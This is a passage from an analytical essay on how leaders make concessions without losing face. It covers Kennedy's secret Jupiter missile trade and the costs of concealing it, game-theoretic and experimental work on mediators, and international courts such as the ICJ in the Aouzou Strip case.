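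Cheating would also have been easy to detect. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) models a related problem, in which a hostile state pretends to cooperate while planning to exploit its rival. Officials must communicate to carry out such a policy, which risks exposing it, but communicating less makes the policy less effective. Apparent cooperation is therefore some evidence of good intentions, especially when a government finds it hard to hide what it is doing. Kennedy could have hidden his intentions for a few months, but the Soviets would have noticed if the fifteen missiles were still in Turkey after the deadline.

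The two leaders also expected to rely on each other's promises again. They had started a private correspondence in 1961 during the Berlin crisis, and after the Cuban settlement Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin agreed to keep meeting. If President Kennedy had broken his promise, he would have damaged a channel he might need in the next crisis. Khrushchev also had a precedent in the Thailand withdrawal, although that concession was much less sensitive.

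Research on other private messages also suggests that leaders take them seriously. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) analysed more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963 to see what changed the White House's view of Soviet resolve. Private statements had more effect than public ones, though material actions had much more than either. Katagiri and Min think public statements suffer from noise. An American monitoring service recorded over 10,700 Soviet items on Berlin alone, and governments often aim public statements at several audiences at once. A private message can be clearer because it has one intended reader.

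Their study measured beliefs about resolve, however, and a leader may believe a private threat without trusting a private promise. In *Assessing Credibility*, Framel (2023) found that during the Cuban crisis Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes believed each other's private messages despite knowing they might be bluffs, but that both struggled to make their interests credible in public and in private.

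The Jupiters' low military value probably helped as well. Bernstein describes them as inaccurate, needing hours to prepare for firing, and so thin-skinned that a sniper's bullet could disable one. They were useful only for striking first and were more likely to attract an attack than to deter one. In February 1961 a congressional committee had urged the government to send a Polaris submarine instead. If Kennedy had cheated, he would have kept some nearly useless missiles while risking exposure and the loss of his private channel to Moscow.

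Because the missiles were obsolete, Khrushchev could also learn less from the concession. Even a very resolute president might have given them up to avoid a nuclear war, so Kennedy's agreement was weak evidence that he would yield on something important. If the United States had still needed the missiles, Khrushchev would have had more reason to doubt Kennedy's promise to remove them, and more reason to think he could push Kennedy further if Kennedy kept it.

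## What does a secret concession cost later?

Kennedy removed the Jupiter missiles from Turkey as he had promised, but he and his officials misled former presidents, senators, allies and the public to hide the reason. Critics have blamed the secrecy for harm ranging from one diplomat's damaged reputation to the Vietnam War. Some of these charges have much better evidence than others.

### How Kennedy hid the trade

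Kennedy began hiding the deal over Turkey within hours of Khrushchev's broadcast on 28 October. According to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022), he telephoned the three living former presidents. He told Eisenhower that the United States "couldn't get into" such a deal, told Truman that he had rejected one, and told Hoover that the Soviets had gone back to a more reasonable position. His secret taping system recorded the calls.

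Other officials kept up the denials. In December, McNamara told the Turkish defence minister that Washington had firmly refused to discuss the Jupiters with the Russians, according to a record in the Wilson Center's archive. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on Cuban Developments* (1963) records Rusk telling senators in January that the removal of the Jupiters had nothing to do with Cuba. Even the Air Force leaders responsible for dismantling the missiles did not know about the agreement.

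Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, suffered most directly. On 17 October he had privately advised Kennedy that missile bases anywhere should be negotiable. Three days later he proposed offering to give up the American naval base at Guantánamo, and perhaps discussing the missiles in Turkey and Italy later. Kennedy turned the plan down, but a week later he secretly offered to remove the missiles in Turkey.

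In December, Alsop and Bartlett (1962), two journalists close to the president, attacked Stevenson in the *Saturday Evening Post*. Their article, *In Time of Crisis*, quoted Rusk's remark that the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" and "the other fellow just blinked". It also quoted an unnamed official who said "Adlai wanted a Munich", a reference to the 1938 agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia.

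That official was apparently Kennedy himself. The historian Gregg Herken, drawing on Alsop's letters and interviews with his family, found that the president had pencilled the Munich line into a draft. Kornbluh (2022), in *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson*, quotes a milder account from Bartlett, in which Kennedy saw the passage on Stevenson before publication and did not object. Either way, Kennedy misled Stevenson by writing to him that he had not talked to any newspapermen about the crisis. Stevenson, who was still negotiating the final terms of the settlement at the United Nations, said the article had done "incalculable damage".

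The truth about the missile trade came out slowly. Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, appeared in 1969, after his death. Sorensen had cut its explicit references to a deal, so readers learned only that Kennedy had refused a bargain but had said the missiles would soon be gone. Khrushchev's memoirs described the trade plainly in 1974. In 1982 six of President Kennedy's advisers confirmed the private assurance in Time's *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, but still denied that it was a deal. Between 1987 and the early 1990s, the White House tapes, Bundy's memoir, Sorensen's confession and Dobrynin's cables established that it had been one.

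An attentive reader could therefore have guessed the truth long before officials admitted it, but the old story persisted. Charles Peters, the founding editor of the *Washington Monthly*, learned of the promise from an article his magazine ran in 1972. When he called Bartlett to tell him, Bartlett didn't believe it.

### Did later leaders learn the wrong lesson?

Leslie Gelb, a former president of the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that keeping Kennedy's concession in the Cuban missile crisis secret distorted American policy for fifty years. In *Lessons From the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Gelb and Gwertzman, 2012), he described a myth in which the Soviets gave up everything, Kennedy gave up nothing, and American military superiority and willpower won. Later presidents who wanted to compromise had to match a standard of toughness that Kennedy had not met. Gelb thought that standard still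 made it harder to bargain with Iran and the Taliban.

Politicians have cited the Cuban missile crisis as proof that firmness works. Reuters' *Cuban Missile Crisis Proved Compromise Is Key* (2012), by the political scientist Graham Allison, gives examples from Lyndon Johnson in 1964, George W. Bush in 2002 and Benjamin Netanyahu in 2012. But Bush and Netanyahu spoke long after historians had exposed the secret trade, and politicians often look for a precedent after they have chosen a policy.

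Vietnam is a better test, because Johnson made his main decisions there while the promise was still secret. As vice-president he had favoured removing the missiles from Turkey. Peters later asked Sorensen who had known about the promise, and Sorensen did not name Johnson. McNamara said he had not told Johnson. Peters suggests that Johnson may have gone into Vietnam thinking he had been too soft over Cuba and now had to stand firm. He also thinks the false story about Cuba increased public support for the war in 1964 and 1965.

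Neither Peters nor Gelb cites a document that shows Johnson reasoning this way, and there are other explanations for what he did. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices* attributes the escalation of 1965 partly to his belief that Congress would kill his social reforms if he backed away in Vietnam. Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) studies the historical comparisons behind the 1965 decisions, mainly those with Korea, Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu.

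A further difficulty is that some of Johnson's most important advisers knew about the trade. The Wilson Center's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* lists Bundy, McNamara and Rusk among the nine officials who knew, and all three helped to make policy on Vietnam. The military historian Eliot Cohen, whose essay the United States Institute of Peace discusses, blames the overconfidence that the crisis gave the presidents' aides. That overconfidence would be a result of winning, and disclosing the trade might not have prevented it.

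Others doubt that the lesson was so wrong. Sestanovich (2012), in *Of Myths and Missiles*, points out that before Khrushchev heard of the offer on Turkey, he had already told his colleagues he would back down, and argues that he did so because he feared American military action. Kennedy also made a public concession by promising not to invade Cuba. Even Alsop and Bartlett reported that promise, along with Kennedy's warning that a showdown would not always make Khrushchev retreat.

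The secret probably reinforced a dislike of compromise that was already strong in American politics, but nobody has shown that it changed a decision on Vietnam. Its effect on people who recommended compromise is clearer. Officials who read the *Post* without knowing that the president had just made a trade could conclude that proposing one would get them compared to Hitler's appeasers.

### Voters, allies and Khrushchev

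Americans voted in congressional elections nine days after the crisis ended, without knowing what Kennedy had conceded. The six advisers argued in 1982 that he had promised only what was within his own powers and needed no approval from Congress. That answers the legal objection, but senators were still entitled to a true answer when they questioned Rusk. Persuading Turkey had also required military aid, which Congress funds. Voters and senators might well have approved of the bargain, but secrecy prevented them from judging it.

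According to the Wilson Center, Turkey's defence minister worried that losing the Jupiter missiles would damage his country's confidence in the United States and leave it in a condition of "aloneness". He did not know that McNamara was keeping a promise to Moscow. If his government had known, it could have asked for more in return. Turkey probably lost little militarily by giving up the obsolete missiles, so the deception was more about why the United States was removing them than about how safe Turkey would be without them.

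The Soviet leadership removed Khrushchev from power in October 1964, but it is unclear how much his apparent defeat over Cuba contributed. His son Sergei, in Time's *My Father Nikita Khrushchev's Downfall*, recalled that the missile crisis was among the charges, along with Suez and relations with China. Khrushchev replied that the leaders had made all those decisions together. A newspaper report from the time, held in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, mentions 29 allegations, including the criticism that he had put missiles in Cuba in the first place. The CIA (1964) could not identify any clearly authentic account of what had triggered his removal.

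The Cuban missile crisis probably weakened Khrushchev, but there is little sign that the secrecy of the American concession on the Jupiter missiles weakened him further. The men who removed him included his colleagues on the Presidium, the one group he had been free to tell about it.

### What can go wrong while the secret lasts

The Soviet government knew about the secret Jupiter trade, which Robert Kennedy had said could ruin his career if it became public. It apparently never used the information against him, even when he ran for president in 1968. The first important Soviet account of his meeting with Dobrynin appeared in 1970, after his death, and did not mention the Jupiters. Another adversary might have tried blackmail. Each denial also made a potential leak more damaging. In October 1962 a leak would have exposed the trade, but by February 1963 it would also have exposed a false statement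 to the Senate.

Talks that are only partly secret create different problems. The Fletcher Russia and Eurasia Program's *Secrecy and Mediation in the Russo‑Ukrainian War* summarises a talk by Mikhail Troitskiy on negotiations that are publicly known but whose substance is hidden. A mediator in such talks cannot say who is obstructing them, and so takes the blame for delays. The parties can also back out easily. In 2025 Kyiv and its European partners were reportedly interested in a tentative Russian idea of exchanging parts of occupied southern Ukraine for unoccupied parts of the Donbas. Moscow then dropped the idea, with little consequence because the offer had never been published.

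A secretly negotiated deal may also fail once people learn what is in it. Israeli and Palestinian negotiators worked out the Oslo agreement of 1993 in secret and then had to win support for it at home. In *Secret Diplomacy and the "Dirty Hand" Problem*, Bjola (2014) reports a common explanation that the agreement failed because secrecy led the negotiators to overestimate what they could carry out against domestic opposition. Continuing violence also damaged the agreement, so it is hard to say how much secrecy contributed to the failure. Kennedy faced less of this risk because he needed no vote and could carry out his concession in six months, whereas Oslo required years of cooperation from people who had not known about the talks.

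### The case for secrecy

The best defence of Kennedy is that the alternative might have been nuclear war. On 27 October he told his advisers that they might soon be bombing and perhaps invading Cuba "all because we wouldn't take missiles out of Turkey". He expected that once the fighting started, the NATO allies would lose their courage and decide the trade had been a good proposition after all. Chris Matthews argues in *How John F. Kennedy's Appeasement Strategy Averted a Nuclear Holocaust* (The New Republic, 2012) that Kennedy did what was necessary by offering a deal he knew he could not sell to Americans.

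Kennedy spoke of a nuclear exchange killing seventy million people in ten minutes. On that figure, reducing the chance of war by one percentage point would save 700,000 lives on average. Of the harms that critics attribute to the secret, only the Vietnam War is on that scale, and the evidence linking it to the secret is weak.

Six of Kennedy's advisers wrote in Time that a leader should give a secret assurance only if he can keep it and no other course can avoid grave damage to the country's legitimate interests. Kennedy met the first condition. It is less clear that he met the second, because he had a fallback plan for the United Nations to propose the trade openly, and Khrushchev was ready to retreat anyway. But when Kennedy sent his brother to Dobrynin, he could not have known that Khrushchev was ready to retreat, and an open trade might have split NATO.

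This defence covers the promise and some period of silence afterwards, but not the attack on Stevenson, which went well beyond keeping quiet. It also does not explain why nobody told Johnson about the promise once he was president, even though the missiles had already been removed by then.

### Limiting the damage

One remedy is to publish secret concessions after a fixed delay. In the earlier bargaining example, each side lost 8 in reputation by settling openly, and a deal was possible only if their combined losses were no more than 12. Suppose one side's concession is kept secret, and the damage from disclosing it halves every five years as the dispute fades and leaders leave office. Publishing it after five years would reduce that side's loss to 4 and the combined loss to 12, which makes a deal just possible. Publishing it after ten years would reduce the combined loss to 10, which leaves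 some room to bargain.

A long delay before disclosure protects leaders better, but others act on a false history in the meantime. Johnson escalated the war in Vietnam less than three years after the missile crisis, so a rule requiring disclosure after ten years would not have helped him or the voters who supported him. Delayed disclosure mostly helps historians and later governments. It may also discourage some lies, since officials would know that the truth will eventually be released.

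Troitskiy recommends confidential briefings for legislators, allies and community leaders, so that the terms of a deal do not surprise them. The Kennedy administration had a chance to give one in January 1963, when Rusk met senators behind closed doors. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's transcript, eleven senators attended, including Hubert Humphrey, who later became Johnson's vice-president.

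Briefing legislators increases the number of people who can leak the secret. If each person who knows has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others, nine people have a 91% chance of keeping it for that year. Adding eleven senators lowers the chance to 82%. Briefed legislators can challenge a bad bargain in private, but they cannot tell voters about it, so briefing them restores only part of the lost accountability.

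Governments can also negotiate in secret and publish the whole agreement at the end. Troitskiy observed that Washington's more successful crisis diplomacy in 2025 stayed confidential until concrete steps were ready and then went public quickly. This approach hides the offers and retreats, so observers find it harder to tell who gave in first. It suits disputes in which the public would accept the final terms but would punish its leaders for the haggling. It would not have solved Kennedy's problem, because he needed to hide one of the final terms. He could still have told Johnson and a few senators in confidence, and left the public record to be corrected later.

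## Why is it easier to yield to a mediator than to an opponent?

A secret concession protects a leader only until someone discloses it. A leader who works through a mediator, a third party that helps the sides reach an agreement but cannot impose one, can concede openly and say the terms came from someone else. Mediators also do other jobs, some of which have little to do with saving face.

### What mediators do

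A mediator's simplest job is to carry offers. A government that makes an offer directly to its enemy can look weak if the enemy refuses, and in formal talks it cannot easily take the offer back. Pruitt (2008), in *Back-channel Communication in the Settlement of Conflict*, points out that secret channels reduce these risks. Both sides usually understand that proposals are tentative, and if outsiders find out, leaders can say that the people involved had no authority to negotiate. Israel, for example, sent two university professors to the first five of the twelve Oslo meetings and did not send officials until the sixth.

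Sometimes messages pass through several intermediaries. In the 1980s and 1990s Gerry Adams, who led Sinn Féin, the IRA's political wing, talked to John Hume, a moderate nationalist. Hume talked to officials of the Irish Republic, and they talked to the British government. The public knew about some of these conversations but not that Hume and the Irish officials were passing messages between Adams and the British. Adams's public speeches stayed fierce, and the IRA went on fighting.

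The same protection helps in much smaller disputes. According to *The role of caucusing in community mediation*, people need to be able to suggest ideas without seeming to concede, and those who distrust each other can do this in private with the mediator. An offer that a leader can disown makes it safer to explore a deal, but the leader must still make the final concession where others can see it.

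A mediator can propose the terms as its own. Each side then accepts the mediator's plan rather than its opponent's demand, so observers learn less about either side's resolve. The mediator can also take the blame for terms the public dislikes, or assure the public that its leader is being sensible rather than timid in compromising.

Rewards and pressure, such as aid, security guarantees and threats of sanctions, work differently, by changing the value of settling or fighting. They may compensate a government for a damaged reputation, but they do not prevent the damage. Pressure can also serve as an excuse, and Beardsley (2013), in *Using the Right Tool for the Job*, notes that leaders may need it to shield them from a backlash over unpopular concessions. This excuse is risky, though, because American threats made Chinese respondents less forgiving of a concession, while United Nations mediation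 made them more forgiving.

### Conceding in the laboratory

The best-known experiment on the subject is in Pruitt and Johnson's (1970) *Mediation as an aid to face saving in negotiation*, where 96 undergraduates each bargained with an opponent over a single issue. According to Kang's (1991) *Face Strategies in Negotiation*, the students played buyers and earned more if they reached an agreement. The sellers were confederates who followed a fixed schedule of concessions. The experimenters told some students that they had plenty of time and others that time was very short, and for the second group they set a loudly ticking timer going. A mediator then suggested a price halfway between the two positions, and at the end the students rated their own strength.

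The mediator's suggestion, time pressure and a seller who had moved quickly towards agreement each produced substantial concessions. Students who were short of time also felt weaker than the others. The mediator's intervention relieved this feeling, especially in students who were torn about whether to concede.

*The Impact of Alternative Modes of Third Party Intervention* (Bigoness, 1974) lists some limits. Pruitt and Johnson had predicted that a mediator would help most when time was short and when the seller had moved slowly or conceded little, but none of these predictions had statistically significant support. The sellers' schedule was also meant to prevent a deal before the mediator stepped in. Some students may have moved to a halfway price because it looks fair. The clearest evidence for face-saving is therefore the students' ratings of their own strength, which measure how conceding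 felt to them, not what the seller thought of them.

An earlier experiment by Podell and Knapp, which Bigoness also describes, did look at the other side's view. College students played union negotiators against a research assistant who posed as another student and took a hard line for management. Once the two sides were deadlocked, management offered two equal concessions on different issues, one directly and one through a mediator. The students thought management had weakened its position less when the concession came through the mediator. This is more encouraging than the mirror experiment between China and Japan, where the excuses tested generally failed to impress outsiders. But the mediator was evidently a professor, and the students may have deferred to the professor's status.

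Other experiments suggest that expecting a mediator can delay agreement. Bigoness had pairs of students bargain over a labour contract and told them what would follow if they failed. Eleven pairs settled when they expected no third party. Only two of the twenty pairs expecting a mediator settled before the mediator arrived, and this group also exchanged the fewest bids. Johnson and Tullar (1972), in *Style of third party intervention, face-saving and bargaining behavior*, found that people with a strong need to save face were more conciliatory when they expected no intervention at all. A likely reason is that bargainers have little reason to concede to an opponent if they can concede to a mediator later.

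### When leaders want a mediator

Governments seem to seek mediators partly for political cover when they make concessions. Beardsley (2010), in *Pain, pressure and political cover*, analysed international crises since the First World War and found that mediation was more likely when leaders risked punishment at home for seeking peace, and when the sides were more inclined to make concessions. Mediation was also more likely in damaging conflicts, but leaders appeared to need less cover for conceding when the damage was very high.

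That last result fits the Bayesian account, since even a very resolute government would want to end a ruinous war. Leaders in an inconclusive conflict that has done little damage have a harder time explaining why they had to give way. But the statistics can't show what leaders were thinking, and leaders in trouble at home may also want a mediator who can offer them something to show for the deal.

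Cover is hard to separate from everything else that comes with a mediator. Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues (2006), in *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes*, compared three styles across crises from 1918 to 2001:

- Facilitation means hosting talks and passing on information.
- Formulation means taking part in the substance and proposing terms.
- Manipulation means using rewards and threats to change what the sides want.

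Manipulation was the most effective style of mediation for producing formal agreements and calming the crisis, while facilitation was the most effective for reducing tension in the long term. Formulation, the style closest to conceding to someone else's proposal, was not the most effective on any of the three measures. This counts against treating a mediator's proposal as a strong remedy by itself. But the styles overlap, since a mediator with money and troops also makes proposals, and none of the measures tracks how a settlement affected either side's reputation.

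These comparisons also have to account for which disputes get a mediator. Beardsley (2006), in *Politics by Means Other than War*, argues that people give President Carter too much credit for the 1978 Camp David agreement between Egypt and Israel. The two countries had fought five wars, and Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had already taken the political risk of visiting Jerusalem in 1977. Both countries wanted to know that success was possible before going to Camp David, because failure there would have alienated the United States. After correcting for such selection, Beardsley still found that mediation helped.

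### Can a mediator without information achieve anything?

Game theorists have questioned whether a mediator who only carries messages does anything useful. *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) begins with an example in which two countries dispute a prize, valued here at 100, and each has an even chance of winning a war. War would cost the first country 10. It would cost the second either 10 or 50, and the first country thinks these equally likely.

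The first country makes one demand, which the second can accept or reject. If it demands 60, the second country always accepts, since the remaining 40 is at least as good as war. If it demands all 100, the second country gives in only if war would cost it 50. Otherwise they fight, and the first country averages 40. Demanding everything is therefore worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70,

which is better than a safe 60. The first country takes the gamble, and there is an even chance of war.

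If the second country would lose little by fighting, it would like to say so. But it would say the same if it dreaded war, because it would then get 40 instead of nothing. A mediator does not solve this problem. A country that dreads war has the same reason to lie to a mediator who will pass the message on, and if the mediator keeps the message secret, the first country learns nothing from it.

Fey and Ramsay proved that this holds much more widely. When the sides are unsure about each other's costs or resolve, and either can always choose war over a settlement, a mediator with no information of its own can achieve nothing that direct talks could not. This is true regardless of the mediator's biases or the number of private meetings. Fey and Ramsay also reanalysed data on 688 disputes between states and found that such mediators had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended.

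The theorem still allows mediators to help if they have information of their own. In 1990 the American envoy Robert Gates showed Indian and Pakistani leaders what American intelligence and war games implied about a war between them. But the two sides still have to believe such a mediator. Kydd argues in *Which Side Are You On?* that neutrality can make this harder, because a neutral mediator who just wants peace has a reason to tell each side that the other will fight, whether or not it is true. A mediator who favours one side would tell that side if its opponent were bluffing, so that side can trust the mediator's warning that the opponent will fight.

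Kydd gives two examples of true warnings. In 1982 Secretary of State Alexander Haig, who sympathised with Britain, warned the Argentine leader, General Galtieri, that the British would fight for the Falkland Islands. "Why are you telling me this?" Galtieri replied. "The British won't fight." In 1999, as NATO was preparing to invade Kosovo, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin took a warning to Belgrade. The Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, whom Russia had supported, accepted NATO's latest terms. Kydd acknowledges a rival view that Russia no longer shared Milosevic's interests by then and that the threat of invasion mattered little.

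### Keeping each side guessing

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, reached a more favourable conclusion about mediators who have no information of their own. In their model, each side is unsure of the other's strength, and so of its own chances of winning. A mediator can help by collecting both sides' secrets and revealing only part of them.

An invented example shows how. Two sides dispute a prize worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of it. A strong side would get 64 by fighting a weak one, which would get 16. Two equally matched sides would get 40 each. Each side is as likely to be strong as weak, and only that side knows which. A strong side that doesn't know its opponent's strength won't accept an even split, because it would get 52 on average by fighting. So a mediator privately asks each side how strong it is and then follows a rule that both sides know.

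| What the sides report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Always proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 64–36 for the strong side 70% of the time, and 50–50 otherwise |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 in 42% of cases, and otherwise quits, which leads to war |

A strong side that receives an even offer cannot tell whether its opponent is weak. The chance that the opponent is weak is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.42), or about 42%, which makes fighting worth about 50, so the strong side gains nothing by refusing. It would have refused if it had known that its opponent was weak. A weak side could pretend to be strong, but if its opponent really were strong, the mediator would often quit and leave the weak side with a war worth only 16. This risk slightly outweighs the gain from lying. War happens in about 15% of cases.

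Hörner and colleagues found that the best rule of this kind prevents more wars than one or two rounds of direct talks when war would be very destructive or the sides know little about each other. But the mediator must be willing to walk away and let a war happen. If the sides expect the mediator to keep trying whatever they say, they have less reason to tell the truth, and mediation may do no better than direct talks.

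The two results are compatible. An opponent's strength affects what a country can expect from fighting, so hiding it can change the country's decision to fight, whereas the opponent's private costs affect only what the opponent will accept. Resolve is closer to these private costs, which Fey and Ramsay modelled, so their pessimistic result is more relevant to a reputational deadlock.

Even so, their theorem doesn't undermine the main argument for face-saving. In their model, a country values the same terms equally whoever proposed them, but face-saving works only if the proposer matters. In the earlier bargaining example, a deal would become possible if accepting the same terms from a mediator cut each side's reputational loss from 8 to 5, even though nobody had learned anything about anyone's resolve.

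Kydd's theory casts more doubt on the idea that a mediator can vouch for a compromise. When a mediator praises a deal, the public must ask whether the mediator would have praised any deal. By that logic, an endorsement should carry more weight from a mediator who shares the public's interests and would have criticized bad terms.

### U Thant and the unused plan

In October 1962 U Thant, the acting Secretary-General of the United Nations, made it possible for Kennedy and Khrushchev to yield to him instead of to each other. He proposed that the Soviet Union stop sending arms to Cuba during negotiations and that both sides avoid a confrontation at the blockade line. Khrushchev agreed on 26 October. He could keep his ships away from the American navy because the United Nations had asked him to.

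Thant also promoted the bargain that later formed the public settlement, an American promise not to attack Cuba in return for the removal of the missiles. He raised the idea in the Security Council on 24 October, and two days later he pressed it on Stevenson and telephoned Rusk about it. Thant said he had taken it from a General Assembly speech by Cuba's president, Osvaldo Dorticós, who said Cuba would need no weapons if the United States could prove it would not attack. *Unsung Mediator*, a sympathetic history of Thant's role, also reports a suggestion by the historians Ernest May and Philip Zelikow that Khrushchev may have planted the idea through a Soviet official in New York, which would mean he was testing his own offer under Thant's name.

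Kennedy prepared to do the same with the missiles in Turkey. On 27 October he had Rusk contact Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official then at Columbia University, with a statement calling for the removal of the missiles from both Cuba and Turkey. If Khrushchev rejected the secret offer, Rusk would signal Cordier to give the statement to Thant to propose as his own. Kennedy could then accept his own proposal as a request from the United Nations.

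One advantage of the plan over the secret trade was that Khrushchev would not have had to know who wrote Thant's proposal. But Khrushchev had demanded the same trade in public that morning, so allies and voters might still have seen Kennedy as giving in to him. If they had found out who really wrote the proposal, that would have made the impression worse.

The plan was never used, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. Thant's proposals made retreat easier, but much of the pressure to retreat came from elsewhere. On 26 October Khrushchev learned that American forces were one step from a war footing and that hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties.

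### A mediator that wanted the credit

Thant's usefulness depended on leaders being willing to say they were responding to him. India, by contrast, did not credit a mediator in May 2025, when four days of air, missile and drone attacks between India and Pakistan ended. On 10 May President Trump announced on social media that the two countries had agreed to a ceasefire after talks mediated by the United States. Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, thanked him. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said that a senior Pakistani officer had telephoned his Indian counterpart that afternoon and that the two had agreed to stop firing.

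Both accounts may be partly true, since American officials had been telephoning both governments and the two militaries still had to settle the details. But the two versions had different implications for face. India has long insisted that it and Pakistan must settle their disputes alone, especially over Kashmir, so accepting a mediator would itself have been a concession. A telephone call from the Pakistani officer also let India present Pakistan as the side that had asked to stop. Pakistan has long wanted outside involvement in Kashmir, so it had good reason to credit Washington. In June it said it would nominate Trump for the Nobel Peace Prize.

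Trump made India's position harder by repeating his claim and saying that he had used trade as leverage. By his account, India had yielded to American pressure, the kind of excuse that Chinese respondents had punished. A mediator who cared only about India's reputation would have let India give its own account. According to Misri, Prime Minister Narendra Modi told Trump by telephone in June that India had never accepted mediation and never would. The ceasefire held despite this disagreement, so the two sides did not need to agree on who had arranged it.

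### Fragile agreements and stalling

In *Agreement without peace?*, Beardsley (2008) studied crises from 1918 to 2001 and found that mediation makes it easier to settle in the short run but can produce less durable agreements. Over time, the mediator's influence fades, the sides' demands change, and the incentives that made the deal attractive disappear.

Rwanda is the worst example. In his later article on leverage, Beardsley describes how outside governments pushed the parties to sign the Arusha Accords in 1993 and promised a peacekeeping force to protect the deal. The force arrived late and was weaker than expected, and Hutu extremists, whom the peace process had excluded, used the opening to prepare the genocide of 1994. In Bosnia, strong American pressure and NATO bombing stopped the killing in 1995, though the peace remained precarious. The former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari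 had no such power when he mediated in Aceh, Indonesia, in 2005. His settlement lasted better, but a tsunami and Indonesian military gains had already made both sides more willing to stop fighting.

Beardsley concludes in *The Mediation Dilemma* that relying on mediators raises the risk of a later return to fighting, while refusing them risks more bloodshed now. Political cover from a mediator may add less to the later risk than money or threats do, since leaders need cover most when they sign. But a leader who tells voters that the mediator dictated the terms gives the next leader an argument for abandoning them. Pruitt adds that deals made through secret channels can depend on too few people, and recommends taking the time to bring a broad coalition of moderates into the agreement.

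Some parties accept mediation with no intention of settling. They may want time to rearm, or to look reasonable while the war continues. Accepting a mediator is fairly safe both for a government that wants peace and for one that is stalling, so the other side learns little from the acceptance. Beardsley points out that a powerful mediator can make this worse, because the honest party may find it hard to leave talks the mediator wants to continue. A mediator known to quit unproductive talks gives stalling parties less time to exploit.

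## When do courts and international bodies give a government cover to yield?

Opponents at home can attack a leader for choosing to accept a mediator's plan. In arbitration and adjudication, a third party sets the terms in a ruling that the sides have agreed to treat as binding. Arbitrators usually sit for a single dispute, while adjudication uses a standing court such as the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court in The Hague. Neither arbitrators nor courts have an army, so a government that loses must still decide whether to obey.

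### Committing before anyone knows the result

A government agrees to go to court while it might still win, so its consent is little evidence of weakness. If it loses, judges impose the loss, and the government can present compliance as respect for law. Schelling remarked that law can offer a graceful way out of a dispute. The political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing similarly argued that yielding to a wider community is easier than yielding to an opponent. A ruling also limits the concession, because winning a case about one border gives the opponent no rights over any other.

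This cover depends on real uncertainty about the result. If everyone expects a government to lose, going to court looks much like conceding.

The earlier bargaining example shows both the appeal of a court and its weakness. Fighting over a prize worth 10 was worth −1 to each side, and reputational losses of 8 each ruled out a deal. Suppose a court will award everything to one side, with even odds, and that complying costs the loser only 2 in reputation. Before the ruling, each side expects

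0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4,

so both prefer the court to a fight. But the side that loses gets −2 by complying, and fighting is still worth −1. It will comply only if defying the court would cost it more than 1, perhaps in lost aid or in doubts about its other promises.

Now suppose the court gives the winner 8 and the loser 2. Each side still expects 4 beforehand, but the loser now ends up with 0 by complying, which is better than fighting even if defiance costs nothing. In general, a loser complies when

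s − r > F − d,

where s is its share under the ruling, r its reputational loss from complying, F the value of fighting, and d the cost of defying the court. A public promise to obey raises d, and a ruling that gives the loser something raises s.

### Which governments go to court?

Allee and Huth (2006), in *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement*, tested whether leaders use courts for political cover. They analysed nearly 1,500 rounds of talks about disputed territory to see when leaders chose a legal ruling over direct negotiation. They inferred how politically damaging a concession would be at home from circumstances that should make it more damaging. Leaders were more likely to choose a legal ruling when they were highly accountable to a political opposition and when the dispute mattered a great deal to the public.

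Their companion paper, *The Pursuit of Legal Settlements to Territorial Disputes* (2006), compared political cover with a realist explanation, based on power and security, and with one in which law supplies a focal point, an outcome that stands out enough for both sides to converge on it. The results favoured the explanation based on domestic politics.

Law can also serve as a focal point without a court. Huth, Croco and Appel (2013) argue in *Bringing Law to the Table* that when the legal principles are clear and one state has the stronger claim, that state will seek and get better terms in negotiations. A government that gives up territory after a ruling may therefore be yielding partly because of what it has learned about the strength of its claim, and not only because the ruling gives it cover.

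McDowell (2018) notes that power and democracy change slowly, so they cannot easily explain why a government turns to a court in one year and not another. McDowell argues that the main trigger is the failure of non-binding methods such as direct talks and mediation.

A more serious objection is that governments may go to court only when they already mean to settle. If so, a good record of compliance doesn't show that courts changed anyone's behaviour. The objection is weaker against the idea of political cover, because leaders who want to settle but cannot be seen to concede are the ones who need it. The court helps them only if they could not have settled without it. If McDowell is right, many had tried and failed. But Allee and Huth studied governments that were already holding talks, so their results are weak evidence about governments that refuse to discuss a claim at all.

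Trade disputes reduce the selection problem because a member of the World Trade Organization cannot simply refuse to be sued. Some rulings go against a government but accept that parts of its trade measure were justified. This partial validation makes compliance faster and more likely when a legislature has to act, but has no visible effect when the executive can comply alone. This pattern is consistent with the idea that partial validation mainly helps leaders persuade other politicians.

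The political scientist Alexander Thompson, writing about trade disputes, argues that handing decisions to international bodies strengthens executives against legislatures and the interest groups that usually work through them. A leader may go to court partly to get a concession past people who would have blocked it.

### Libya leaves the Aouzou Strip

Libya occupied the Aouzou Strip, a band of desert in northern Chad, in 1973. Chadian forces drove the Libyans out of most of the surrounding region in 1987, and the Organisation of African Unity mediated a ceasefire that September. According to the Better Evidence Project, two years of further talks failed to settle who owned the strip, but the two governments agreed to send the question to the ICJ.

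On 3 February 1994 the court accepted Chad's argument that a 1955 treaty between Libya and France, then the colonial power in Chad, had fixed the border. Libya had claimed older rights from the local inhabitants, the Ottoman Empire and Italy, among others. It lost the entire strip and got nothing in return.

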